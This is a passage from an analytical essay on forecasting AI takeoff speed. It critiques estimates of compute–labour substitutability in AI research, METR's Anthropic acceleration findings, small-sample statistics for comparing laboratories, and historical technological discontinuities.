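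If σ is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling. Ȧ then grows only like A^φ, so progress keeps speeding up only if φ is greater than 1. With φ greater than 1, each improvement would make the next proportional gain easier to find, and a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

An elasticity above 1 therefore permits an explosion from software alone but doesn't guarantee one, and an elasticity below 1 nearly rules it out. For the speed of takeoff, however, the exact value matters more than whether it is above or below 1. With equal weights, research effort can rise to at most twice its starting level if the elasticity is 0.5, 16 times if it is 0.8, and 512 times if it is 0.9. Compute would eventually stop an acceleration in all three cases, but at 0.9 AI could transform the world before that happened.

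### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from how companies respond to prices. A company that wants the cheapest mix of inputs will use more compute per employee as compute gets cheaper relative to labour, and the size of the response reveals σ:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r).

H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If labour became ten times as expensive relative to compute, the company would use about three times as much compute per employee with σ at 0.5, and about 380 times as much with σ at 2.58.

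The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all until 2024. Those spans add up to 25 firm-years, though the number reported for the regressions is 27. Headcounts come from a commercial database that doesn't separate researchers from sales staff. Wages come from company accounts for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI up to 2018, and mostly from job postings and salary websites for the rest. The price of compute is the rental price of the chips each company was probably using.

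This regression gives an elasticity of 2.58. But a realistic test of a new idea may need more compute as models grow, so Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which research depends on how many experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. They measured that number as research compute divided by training compute, which adds the logarithm of training compute to the right-hand side of the regression. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. The model rules out negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

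The split comes from the price trends. Raw compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if compute could replace labour. Experiments near the frontier became more expensive because models grew faster than compute prices fell.

| Sample or method | Raw compute | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 firm-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
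| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate price changes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu call their results qualitatively similar in every check, but this holds only for frontier experiments. Calculating compute prices differently lowered the raw-compute estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, moving it from above 1 to below 1.

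### The one-third assumption

Neither version uses actual data on research compute. The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year.

The estimates would not change if the true ratio of research compute to training compute were different but constant, but they would change if it drifted over time. If research compute rose tenfold relative to training compute each time labour became ten times as expensive relative to compute, the raw-compute elasticity should be 3.58. If research compute fell tenfold instead, the elasticity should be 1.58.

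The assumption does more damage to the frontier-experiments version, because it makes the number of experiments the same for every company in every year. With K equal to a third of training compute T, the left-hand side of the regression becomes

ln(K/H) = ln T − ln 3 − ln H.

But ln T is also on the right-hand side, where it absorbs the ln T on the left, leaving only headcount to explain. The −0.10 therefore means only that, for a given amount of training compute, a company had about 1% more staff when labour was 10% more expensive relative to compute. It does not measure how companies traded staff against experiments. The regression's near-perfect fit (an R² of 0.98) is not reassuring, since training compute appears on both sides. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot.

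They also argue that if the raw-compute version were correct, adding training compute to it should not change the elasticity. This would be a fair test with real data on research compute, but not when research compute is just training compute divided by three.

The raw-compute regression attributes nearly all of the decade's rise in compute per employee to falling compute prices. But companies learned over that period that bigger models work better, which would raise compute per employee too. The regression also assumes that companies could hire as many researchers as they wanted at the going wage. If good researchers were scarce, a company might have bought chips because it couldn't find people, and that purchase would be weak evidence of how well chips replace researchers.

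Better data on research compute would help both versions. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. They cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The other 90% would be nine times the compute used in final runs, rather than the assumed one third, although the two figures may define training differently. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute. Several years of such figures from several companies could replace the one-third assumption.

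### Standard errors from four firms

The standard errors, 0.34 for the raw-compute estimate and 0.18 for the frontier-experiments estimate, are probably too small. Whitfill and Wu clustered them by firm, which allows one firm's results in different years to be related but treats the firms as independent of each other. This method estimates uncertainty from how much the errors vary between firms, so it needs many firms to be reliable and usually understates the uncertainty with only four. DeepMind and OpenAI also account for 20 of the 25 firm-years in the stated spans, so the results depend mostly on two companies.

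A common partial correction is to multiply the standard error by 3.18 instead of 1.96 when calculating a 95% confidence interval. This widens the interval from [1.9, 3.3] to [1.5, 3.7] for raw compute, and from [−0.4, 0.2] to [−0.7, 0.5] for frontier experiments. The two intervals still don't overlap, so the small sample alone doesn't explain the disagreement, and the choice of model matters more.

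The wild cluster bootstrap, which the economists Colin Cameron, Jonah Gelbach and Douglas Miller proposed in 2008, is a better correction. To test whether σ could be 1, an analyst fits the regression with σ fixed at 1 and records the errors. The analyst then creates simulated datasets by flipping a coin for each firm and, on tails, reversing the signs of all that firm's errors. This preserves any relationship between a firm's errors in different years. If the real data give a more extreme result than nearly all the simulated datasets, σ is probably not 1.

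With four firms, there are only 2⁴, or 16, combinations of coin flips for the signs. Reversing every sign gives a result as extreme as the original, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/16, or 12.5%, and the test can never reject σ = 1 at the usual 5% threshold. Analysts can avoid this limit by drawing from six possible multipliers instead of two, which gives 1,296 combinations.

This makes the p-values finer, but it doesn't add a fifth firm, correct the one-third assumption, or help with events that affected all four firms at once. With a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the four firms would count as only 1.6 independent firms.

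### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra approaches the same relationship from the other end, by asking how much AI must speed up researchers to double overall progress.

Overall progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If each contributes half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double. If algorithms contribute two thirds, it has to increase 2.5-fold. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

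Algorithmic progress in turn depends on labour and compute for experiments. Cotra gives them equal weight and assumes an elasticity of 1, so progress grows with the square root of labour. Doubling progress therefore takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more help to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about ten, but stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

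The next table repeats the middle step with other elasticities, keeping equal weights and fixed research compute.

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour needed to double algorithmic progress | Labour needed to triple it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 3.2 times | 5.8 times |
| 1 | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.8 | 4.6 times | 14 times |
| 0.5 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

Cotra's tenfold estimate is reasonable if σ is near 1, but it can't be evidence for that because the calculation assumes it.

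Kwa gives a much lower figure, guessing that research and development would go twice as fast once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. This uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which progress grows with labour to the power 0.55, slightly more than Cotra's 0.5. Greenblatt's exponent would only change Cotra's range from 4–9 to 3.5–7.4, so most of the gap between Kwa's 3.5 and Cotra's ten comes from what they count as doubling. Kwa doubles the pace of research and development, while Cotra doubles overall progress with no extra growth in training compute, then allows for easy ideas running out.

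Kwa also puts a lower bound on a related elasticity, the one between coding and researchers' other work. If the two were perfect complements and coding had taken half of researchers' time, faster coding could at most have doubled the amount of code. By Anthropic's count, the amount of code rose eightfold. With an elasticity of 0.3, that increase would require AI to have made coding about 114 times as fast and researchers to spend only 3.5% of their time on it. Kwa considers this implausible and concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5.

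This is a neat argument, but it concerns two kinds of labour. Deriving a similar limit for labour and compute would require data on the number and size of Anthropic's experiments.

### If METR is right about Anthropic

If METR is right that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, and if growth in research compute did not also speed up, the elasticity cannot be zero, because at zero the extra labour would have achieved nothing. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly concludes that METR's finding rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks. But Davidson thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later, and has always considered this the most plausible version of the worry.

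The finding is much weaker evidence on whether σ is above or below 1. Suppose AI labour doubled algorithmic progress while research compute stayed fixed, with equal weights on the two. If researchers had become 12 times as productive, as staff said in the October polls, σ would be about 0.55. If they had become four times as productive, σ would be 1, and at three times, labour and compute would have to be perfect substitutes. A plausible error in the productivity figure could therefore lead to almost any conclusion about an explosion.

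Research compute probably did not stay fixed either. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. Allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. METR found that training compute did not cause the acceleration, but this does not rule out a contribution from the compute used for experiments. If labour and research compute both doubled, research effort would double whatever σ was, so even an elasticity of zero would be compatible with Anthropic's speed-up.

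The frontier-experiments model also assumes that AI doesn't make small experiments more informative. If it does, the same chips can test more ideas, and labour could speed up research even though large experiments remain essential.

Davidson argues that even if AI didn't cause the acceleration, part of the feedback loop is stronger than it seemed. If progress sped up without much extra research effort, for instance because reinforcement learning opened up easy gains, then research must have been more productive than expected. I don't think this follows, because a one-time jump from a larger model tier would speed up progress for a while without strengthening any part of the loop.

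### Returns to research in other software fields

Other kinds of software provide more data on the return to research, the first term in the feedback condition. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) define this return as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. They collect estimates for five fields by Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI.

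If AI did all the research on fixed hardware, a return of r would make each doubling take 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table applies this formula to the five estimates.

| Field | Return to research | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (solving logic puzzles) | 3.5 | 61% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 77% |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 82% |
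| Linear programming | 1.1 | 94% |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 119% |

Only chess is below 1, which seems to favour an explosion, but the estimates are imprecise. The 5th to 95th percentile range for computer vision is 0.8 to 2.4. For chess, a standard error of 0.15 gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.1.

The fields also differ from modern AI. The chess, logic and linear-programming software in the analysis didn't use deep learning, the neural-network approach behind language models. The reinforcement-learning figure measures data efficiency rather than compute efficiency. Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant field. These fields are less connected to one another than OpenAI and Anthropic are, so they are closer to independent cases, but each provides weaker evidence about language models.

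A more serious problem is how to measure research effort. In computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted the people publishing papers, but those people's computers were also getting much faster. If faster computers made effort double twice as often as the number of authors, the return would be 0.7 instead of 1.4. In an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware, research effort would not get this boost.

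Eth and Davidson's best guess is a return of about 1 to 4. They think that counting improvements made after training could raise the estimates by up to a factor of two, and that counting new capabilities as well as efficiency could raise them by up to another factor of two. It is reasonable to adjust upward for both, but the size of each adjustment is largely a judgement, and it matters a great deal because most of the measured returns are close to 1.

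### Efficiency and capability

All these returns assume that enough weak AI researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that no number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

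For an explosion, efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit progress. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency (0.92 log units a year) by the growth rate of research staff (0.86). The result is 1.07, just above the required 1.

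Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon and the lengths of 96 METR tasks to estimate how much more work AI can do as the horizon grows. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Excluding horizon growth that came from extra compute, the capability return is 3.45. This estimate assumes that long tasks follow the same pattern as shorter ones, and METR has few human timings for long tasks.

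Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published estimates. Both conditions held in 49% of draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. As Tadepalli points out, the 49% is not a probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen.

Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest did. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten, so measuring it better would help more than measuring all the other inputs better combined.

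Tadepalli's model allows an explosion even though σ is below 1 in every draw. This doesn't contradict Whitfill and Wu, because σ measures something different in their model. The scarce input in Tadepalli's model is human work, which AI gradually takes over, whereas in Whitfill and Wu's it is compute for experiments, which better software can't produce. Tadepalli leaves out experimental compute, so if large experiments are essential, an explosion could fail even in the 49% of draws where both conditions hold.

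## What do a few laboratories imply about the next one?

Suppose METR had measured acceleration at four laboratories as closely as it did at Anthropic. Forecasters could use the results to estimate the average acceleration among laboratories, or to predict the acceleration at a fifth. The prediction would be much less certain than the estimate, because the fifth laboratory may be far from the average.

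### The average and the next case

In an invented example, four laboratories have acceleration factors of 1.1, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.9. It is easier to work with the logarithms of these factors, because a doubling and a halving are then equal steps in opposite directions. The logarithms have a mean m of 0.35, which converts back to a factor of about 1.4, and a standard deviation s of 0.23. With n laboratories, the two 95% intervals are

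average: m ± t × s/√n

next laboratory: m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n).

For four cases t is 3.18, above the usual 1.96, because four cases allow only a rough estimate of the spread. The interval for the average is 1.0 to 2.1. The interval for a fifth laboratory, called a prediction interval, is 0.6 to 3.2. All four laboratories sped up, but their results are compatible with a fifth slowing to 60% of its old pace or tripling it.

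Measuring more laboratories would narrow the interval for the average much more than the prediction interval for the next laboratory. With a hundred laboratories that had the same mean and spread, the interval for the average would shrink to between 1.4 and 1.5, but the prediction interval would still run from 0.9 to 2.3, because a larger sample doesn't reduce the differences between laboratories.

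Both calculations assume that the factors are exact and that the laboratories are independent, comparable cases. Real laboratories share chips, ideas and staff, so the effective sample size is smaller than four. If those ties affect all five laboratories equally, the prediction interval is still valid, because the fifth is subject to the same influences as the first four. But the interval is too narrow for a laboratory outside those conditions, such as one founded ten years later that uses different hardware. If the four had a correlation of 0.5, the interval for such a laboratory would be 0.4 to 5.4.

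Medical researchers face the same problem when they combine trials. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed seven trials of the antidepressant vortioxetine. On average, the drug lowered depression scores by 3.57 points more than a placebo did, with a 95% interval of 2.17 to 4.97, so the average benefit was clear. But the widest prediction interval for a similar new trial ran from 8.1 points better than placebo to 0.94 points worse.

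A 95% prediction interval should contain the next case 95% of the time, but only on average over many repetitions of the whole exercise, so a single interval from very few cases can be much too narrow. In one set of simulations with five trials, Mátrai and colleagues found that a method with the correct average coverage gave intervals covering more than 99% of the possible true effects in 60% of cases, offset by a few intervals that covered only 20–60%. An analyst with one interval can't tell which kind it is. If the four laboratories had happened to score 1.4, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.5, the formula would give a narrow interval of 1.3 to 1.7, even if laboratories in general varied far more.

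Some researchers therefore leave prediction intervals out. *Response to commentary on “pembrolizumab in gestational trophoblastic neoplasia”*, which concerns a cancer drug tested in a few small studies, argues that a prediction interval for the share of patients who respond could run from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, which would confuse readers. I think that width is a reason to print the interval, because readers should know if they can infer almost nothing about the next group of patients from the studies.

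A more readable option is to give the chance that the next case passes a meaningful threshold. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting the expected share of comparable studies with a relevant benefit or harm. In the invented example, a fifth laboratory would have about an 87% chance of speeding up at all and a 14% chance of at least doubling its pace.

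### Partial pooling

The other laboratories can also improve the estimate for one that has already been measured. If its own data are noisy, an unusually high result is probably part luck, and the group average helps to correct it. Partial pooling estimates each case from its own data and from the group average, weighted by how reliable each is:

pooled estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × group average, with w = τ²/(τ² + e²).

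Here e is the standard error of the laboratory's own estimate, and τ is the standard deviation of true values between laboratories. If laboratories differ a lot, τ is large and each laboratory's estimate changes little. If they hardly differ, or the measurement is poor, the estimate moves closer to the average, which statisticians call shrinkage.

METR's estimate for Anthropic was 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which implies a standard error of about 0.16 on the log scale. The next table shows how the 1.9 estimate changes if the group average is assumed to be exactly 1.4.

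| Spread between laboratories (τ, log scale) | Weight on Anthropic's own estimate | Pooled estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9% | 1.4 | 1.3–1.6 |
| 0.1 | 28% | 1.5 | 1.3–1.8 |
| 0.2 | 61% | 1.7 | 1.3–2.2 |
| 0.5 | 91% | 1.8 | 1.4–2.5 |

About two thirds of laboratories have factors within roughly 10% of the average if τ is 0.1, and within roughly 20% if τ is 0.2.

The group average of 1.4 is an assumption. It happens to match METR's figure for all developers' models, but that figure doesn't measure Anthropic's rivals.

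Shrinkage is useful here because people pay most attention to the laboratory that seems to be moving fastest, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. But it assumes we had no reason beforehand to expect that laboratory to differ from the rest. If Anthropic relied on AI for its research earlier than the others, its estimate should move towards the average for heavy users of AI, a group that may have only one or two members.

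### How much do laboratories differ?

The answer depends heavily on τ, the spread across laboratories, and four laboratories are too few to estimate it well. Even if the four invented factors were exact, the 95% interval for τ would be 0.13 to 0.86. If each factor had a standard error of 0.16, like Anthropic's, the interval would run from zero to about 0.85. With τ at zero, the estimate for the laboratory at 1.9 would shrink all the way to 1.4, while with τ at 0.85 it would hardly move.

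Analysts therefore have to add a prior, a probability distribution for τ that they choose before looking at the data. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) shows how much this choice can matter, using trials at eight schools of coaching for the SAT, an American college entrance test. With a uniform prior, which favours no value of τ over any other, the data from all eight schools supported a spread in coaching effects of up to about 20 points. With only the first three schools, the same prior left a long tail of unreasonably high values.

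A uniform prior therefore tends to overestimate τ in a small group and shrink the individual estimates too little. Another prior, which many analysts treated as neutral, concentrated τ too close to zero, even with all eight schools. Gelman recommended a uniform prior as a starting point for five or more groups. For fewer, he suggested a weakly informative prior, which makes absurdly large values unlikely but otherwise lets the data determine the estimate. For the three schools, he used one with a scale of 25 points, a little above the spread he expected.

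Another approach is to use the single value of τ that best fits the data, but with few groups that value can be exactly zero, which removes all estimated differences between laboratories. Gelman (2011) describes a method that prevents this by giving τ = 0 no prior probability. The preferred prior has changed too. In *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, Gelman (2018) favoured a half-normal with a scale of 1, which is the right half of a bell curve centred on zero.

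The invented example shows the effect if every laboratory has a standard error of 0.16 and the data and the prior together determine τ. With a uniform prior, the estimate for the fastest laboratory is about 1.7. Gelman's half-normal gives about the same estimate, because a scale of 1 is very loose for logarithms of acceleration factors. A half-normal with a scale of 0.1 gives about 1.5. Someone who expects laboratories to copy each other within months might reasonably choose the tighter prior, while someone who thinks secrecy prevents this might choose a looser one. Data from four laboratories can't settle which view is right, so a careful analyst would publish both estimates.

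### Pooling across model families

Researchers have pooled information across language models in much this way, though for a different purpose. Scaling laws predict a model's performance from its size and the amount of text used to train it. The curves differ between model families, which are sets of related models of different sizes, such as Meta's Llama 3. Most families have too few models to fit a separate curve reliably. Earlier researchers either fitted one curve to all families or fitted a separate curve to each.

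Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, chose a compromise. They treated benchmark scores as products of a few underlying skills, such as reasoning, and modelled family i's level of skill k as

θᵢₖ = αᵢₖ + βₖ · x,

where x contains the logarithms of model size and training text and the product of the two. The slopes βₖ are the same for every family. The intercept αᵢₖ belongs to one family and captures how efficiently it turns compute into skill, so a single model is enough to estimate it.

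Researchers tested the method on one model family at a time, using data from only the smallest model in that family to predict the performance of the larger ones. Across 12 benchmarks, its errors were similar to or smaller than those of rival methods.

*Sloth* pools the slopes completely and doesn't shrink the intercepts at all, so it isn't quite partial pooling. This works well when families start at different levels but gain equally from extra compute. Forecasting takeoff is harder because growth rates may also differ between laboratories, which a model with a shared slope can't represent. *Sloth* also describes how skill changes with model size and the amount of training text, not how fast a company improves from year to year. It usually needs at least one model from the family it predicts, so it would offer little help with a laboratory that has released nothing.

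### The laboratory that used the most AI

Forecasters want to know why laboratories vary, as well as how much, because a fifth laboratory that plans to use AI heavily should be compared with others that did the same. Even if Anthropic used the most AI and sped up the most, that would not by itself show that AI caused the speed-up or that the next heavy user will speed up too.

This resembles two methods that the philosopher John Stuart Mill described in the nineteenth century. The method of agreement looks for the one factor shared by all cases with the same outcome. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of four students who go to the nurse after lunch. They ate different combinations of pizza, hot dogs, chips and cake, but all four ate coleslaw, so coleslaw is the suspected cause. The method of difference compares a case that had the outcome with one that didn't and looks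 for the one factor that differs.

The sociologist Stanley Lieberson, in *Small N's and big conclusions*, argued that with few cases these methods work only under four assumptions, which are normally inappropriate for social processes. The assumptions, all doubtful for AI laboratories, are that the cause always produces its effect, that there is only one cause, that causes do not interact, and that there are no measurement errors.

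If AI use only made a speed-up more likely, luck could easily produce the observed pattern or hide it. Even if AI use and speed-up were unrelated, the heaviest user among four laboratories would have a one in four chance of also speeding up the most, and the rankings of the laboratories by AI use and by speed-up would have a one in 24 chance of matching perfectly.

The most harmful assumption is that speed-ups have a single cause. nostalgebraist points out that nobody credited OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 to coding agents, because agents were not yet good enough. Comparing OpenAI in 2024 with Anthropic in late 2025 by the method of agreement would therefore rule out AI labour as the cause, since it was missing from the first case, and would point to reasoning methods. Comparing Anthropic with a slower rival in 2026 by the method of difference could point to AI labour instead. Both conclusions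 can be right only if speed-ups can have more than one cause.

Causes are also likely to interact. AI labour may speed up research only at laboratories with enough compute to test the extra ideas. A laboratory with plenty of AI labour but few chips would then stay slow, and a researcher using Mill's methods would wrongly conclude that AI labour made no difference.

Measurement error affects both sides of the argument. If two laboratories had true factors of 1.9 and 1.5, each measured with a standard error of 0.16, the slower one would appear faster about one time in seven. AI use is even harder to compare. Anthropic has published how much code its staff merge, and OpenAI has published how much its researchers spend on AI, but neither figure can be converted into the other. It isn't established that Anthropic uses the most AI.

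In *Quality Meets Quantity*, the political scientist Jasjeet Sekhon recommends comparing conditional probabilities, which in this case are the chance of a speed-up with heavy AI use and the chance without it. Sekhon's main example is the claim that foreign threats help cause social revolutions. Geddes had criticised this claim by pointing to threatened countries that had no revolution. Sekhon replies that the objection is valid if the claim is that threats always lead to revolution. If threats only make revolution more likely, we also need to know how often revolutions happen without them.

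Whether heavy users of AI are more likely to speed up than light users is a better question, but answering it takes more cases. Suppose two heavy users both sped up, and so did one of two light users. The estimated probabilities of speeding up are 100% and 50%, which looks like a large effect, but if three of the four laboratories sped up for reasons unrelated to AI, both heavy users would be among them half the time.

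### What case studies can still do

Many case-study researchers think such criticism misunderstands their aim. They often want to explain a particular outcome, such as one country's revolution, rather than estimate an average effect across countries. Much of their evidence comes from inside the case, as in process tracing. METR's interviews and internal data are evidence of this kind and could show that AI caused Anthropic's speed-up even if no other laboratory existed.

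I find this convincing as a defence of studying Anthropic closely, but it doesn't justify predictions about the fifth laboratory. We can use an explanation of one speed-up to predict another only if the next laboratory has the same conditions, and we have to compare cases to know which conditions matter.

Researchers can learn more from comparing laboratories that are alike in most respects, because fewer rival explanations remain for any difference in outcome. The ties between AI laboratories help, since whatever two laboratories share cannot explain a difference between them. But OpenAI and Anthropic introduced reasoning models at different times, and researchers cannot remove that difference by choosing cases carefully.

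Another option is to study every frontier laboratory in depth. There are few enough of them for this to be practical, if they allowed access. Consistent measures of AI use, compute and progress at five laboratories would be much more useful than another year of public benchmark scores, though still far from enough to estimate precise probabilities.

A few cases can be enough to refute a sweeping claim. OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 would be a strong counterexample to the claim that no laboratory can double its pace without AI doing much of the research. It is much harder to show that AI usually speeds up research by a particular amount.

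### Leaving one laboratory out

Whatever method they use, analysts can check whether one case is responsible for the result by removing each laboratory in turn and repeating the calculation. For the four invented laboratories, this gives:

| Laboratory left out | Average of the other three | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.6–4.0 |
| 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.4–5.7 |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.3–5.6 |
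| 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.6–2.8 |

No single laboratory determines the average. The upper end of the prediction interval is far less stable, so nobody should rely on it.

Each row is also a small forecasting test. The missing laboratory falls inside the interval every time, but the intervals are so wide that the test is easy to pass.

Leaving a laboratory out doesn't remove its influence on the others. If a Chinese developer trained its models on Claude's outputs, that developer's results still reflect part of Anthropic's progress after Anthropic's own results are removed. When Maia Polo and colleagues tested a family of instruction-tuned models, which have extra training to follow requests, they guarded against a similar problem by also removing the base models it came from. A forecaster could likewise drop whole groups of closely tied laboratories, but with four or five in total, there would soon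 be none left to analyse. Leaving laboratories out also can't detect an error that affects all of them, such as a flaw in a shared benchmark.

### Reporting every reasonable analysis

An analyst who tries many versions of a calculation and publishes one can mislead readers without meaning to. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives an example from Anthropic's estimates for Claude Mythos Preview. If the trend is taken to break at Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 index points a year, an acceleration factor of 1.86. If the break is placed at Opus 4.6, the next model, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The larger factor depends mostly on one gain of about 8 points in two months.

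The remedy is to list the reasonable choices in advance, run every combination and publish all the results. Three possible break dates, two sets of models and two assumptions about task difficulty give 12 estimates. METR's range across its own alternatives is an example.

These results can also show which conclusions are fragile. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raised METR's time horizon estimates by 28–47% but hardly changed the doubling time.

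Reporting all 12 estimates lets readers spot selective reporting, but if ten of them are close to 1.9, that doesn't mean 1.9 has a ten-in-twelve chance of being right. They use nearly the same data, so if the underlying index overstates recent progress, all 12 estimates will too.

### Averaging over models

When several statistical models fit equally well, choosing one hides the disagreement between them. Model averaging keeps them all and gives more weight to those with better support. One common method uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls as a model fits better and rises with each extra parameter. Each model's weight is proportional to e^(−BIC/2), so two models whose scores differ by 2 get weights of 73% and 27%. Epoch AI used BIC to decide whether its piecewise trend should have a break.

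Averaging makes forecasts less overconfident, but the average can be misleading. The straight line and the hyperbola from earlier matched the same invented scores, but they predict about 188 and 258 for year 6. Their equally weighted average is 223, about 35 points away from each prediction. Reporting both forecasts with their weights is more useful, because readers can then prepare for either.

The method can't help if none of the candidate models is right. When the data barely distinguish between the models, the weights mostly reflect what the analyst believed at the start.

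### Which laboratory is next?

A prediction interval applies only to cases comparable to those in the sample, so analysts should say which laboratories it is meant to cover. The next one could be Google DeepMind, with its own chips and a long research record, or a new company that rents its hardware and does its research with Claude. It could also be Anthropic a year later, in which case the question is whether one laboratory's trend will last, not how laboratories differ.

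Suppose the population is "companies that train frontier language models in 2026, on tasks with checkable answers". We could then learn something about another such company from the four invented laboratories, but very little about a government project or progress on work that needs judgment.

Defining the population of laboratories keeps an analyst from applying a result too broadly, but it doesn't make the result more certain, and a stricter definition leaves fewer cases. Among laboratories that have a frontier model and use AI heavily in research, Anthropic may be the only one with a published outside estimate of its acceleration, and an analyst can't calculate how much laboratories vary from one case.

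## What do earlier technologies and transitions suggest?

Data from a few AI laboratories are weak evidence of how the next one will develop, and none of those laboratories has gone through a takeoff. Forecasters have therefore also studied other inventions, game-playing programs, human evolution and the long history of economic growth. Each comparison relies on a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a base rate. People mostly agree on what happened in those cases, but they disagree about which features should recur in AI and whether those features concern what AI can do or how much it changes the world.

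### Jumps in other technologies

If sudden jumps are rare in technology, forecasters need a specific reason to expect one in AI. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers kept extending until 2020, tried to find out how rare they are. According to AI Impacts (2019), the researchers gathered about ninety suggestions for inventions that might have caused a jump, many from people on Facebook and Quora. They eventually studied 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to the price of books.

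The researchers measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a record had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if no plausible continuation of the old trend would have reached the new point. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust.

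| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
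| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

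The rarity of large, robust jumps depends on whether they are counted per year or per data point. On average, a trend had one such jump per thousand years, but 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. The two rates agree for a trend that gains a data point every 14 years. For an AI index with ten new records a year, the per-year rate implies a 0.1% chance of a jump each year, while the per-data-point rate implies a 13% chance. Both rates are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The ten jumps also aren't fully independent, since four of them come from three closely related measures of speed across the Atlantic.

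The size of a jump also depends on the curve it is measured against. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But warships had been growing more nearly along a hyperbola, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. AI forecasters have the same difficulty because they can't yet tell which curve describes recent progress.

### Why the jumps happened

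Some of the causes of past technological jumps could plausibly recur in AI. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for years before 1919, but couldn't set a transatlantic record until their range reached about 1,600 miles. The first one to cross was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Ballistic missiles were an even clearer case, because a missile has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the ocean at all. Anyone who had followed the speed and range of rockets could have predicted a jump.

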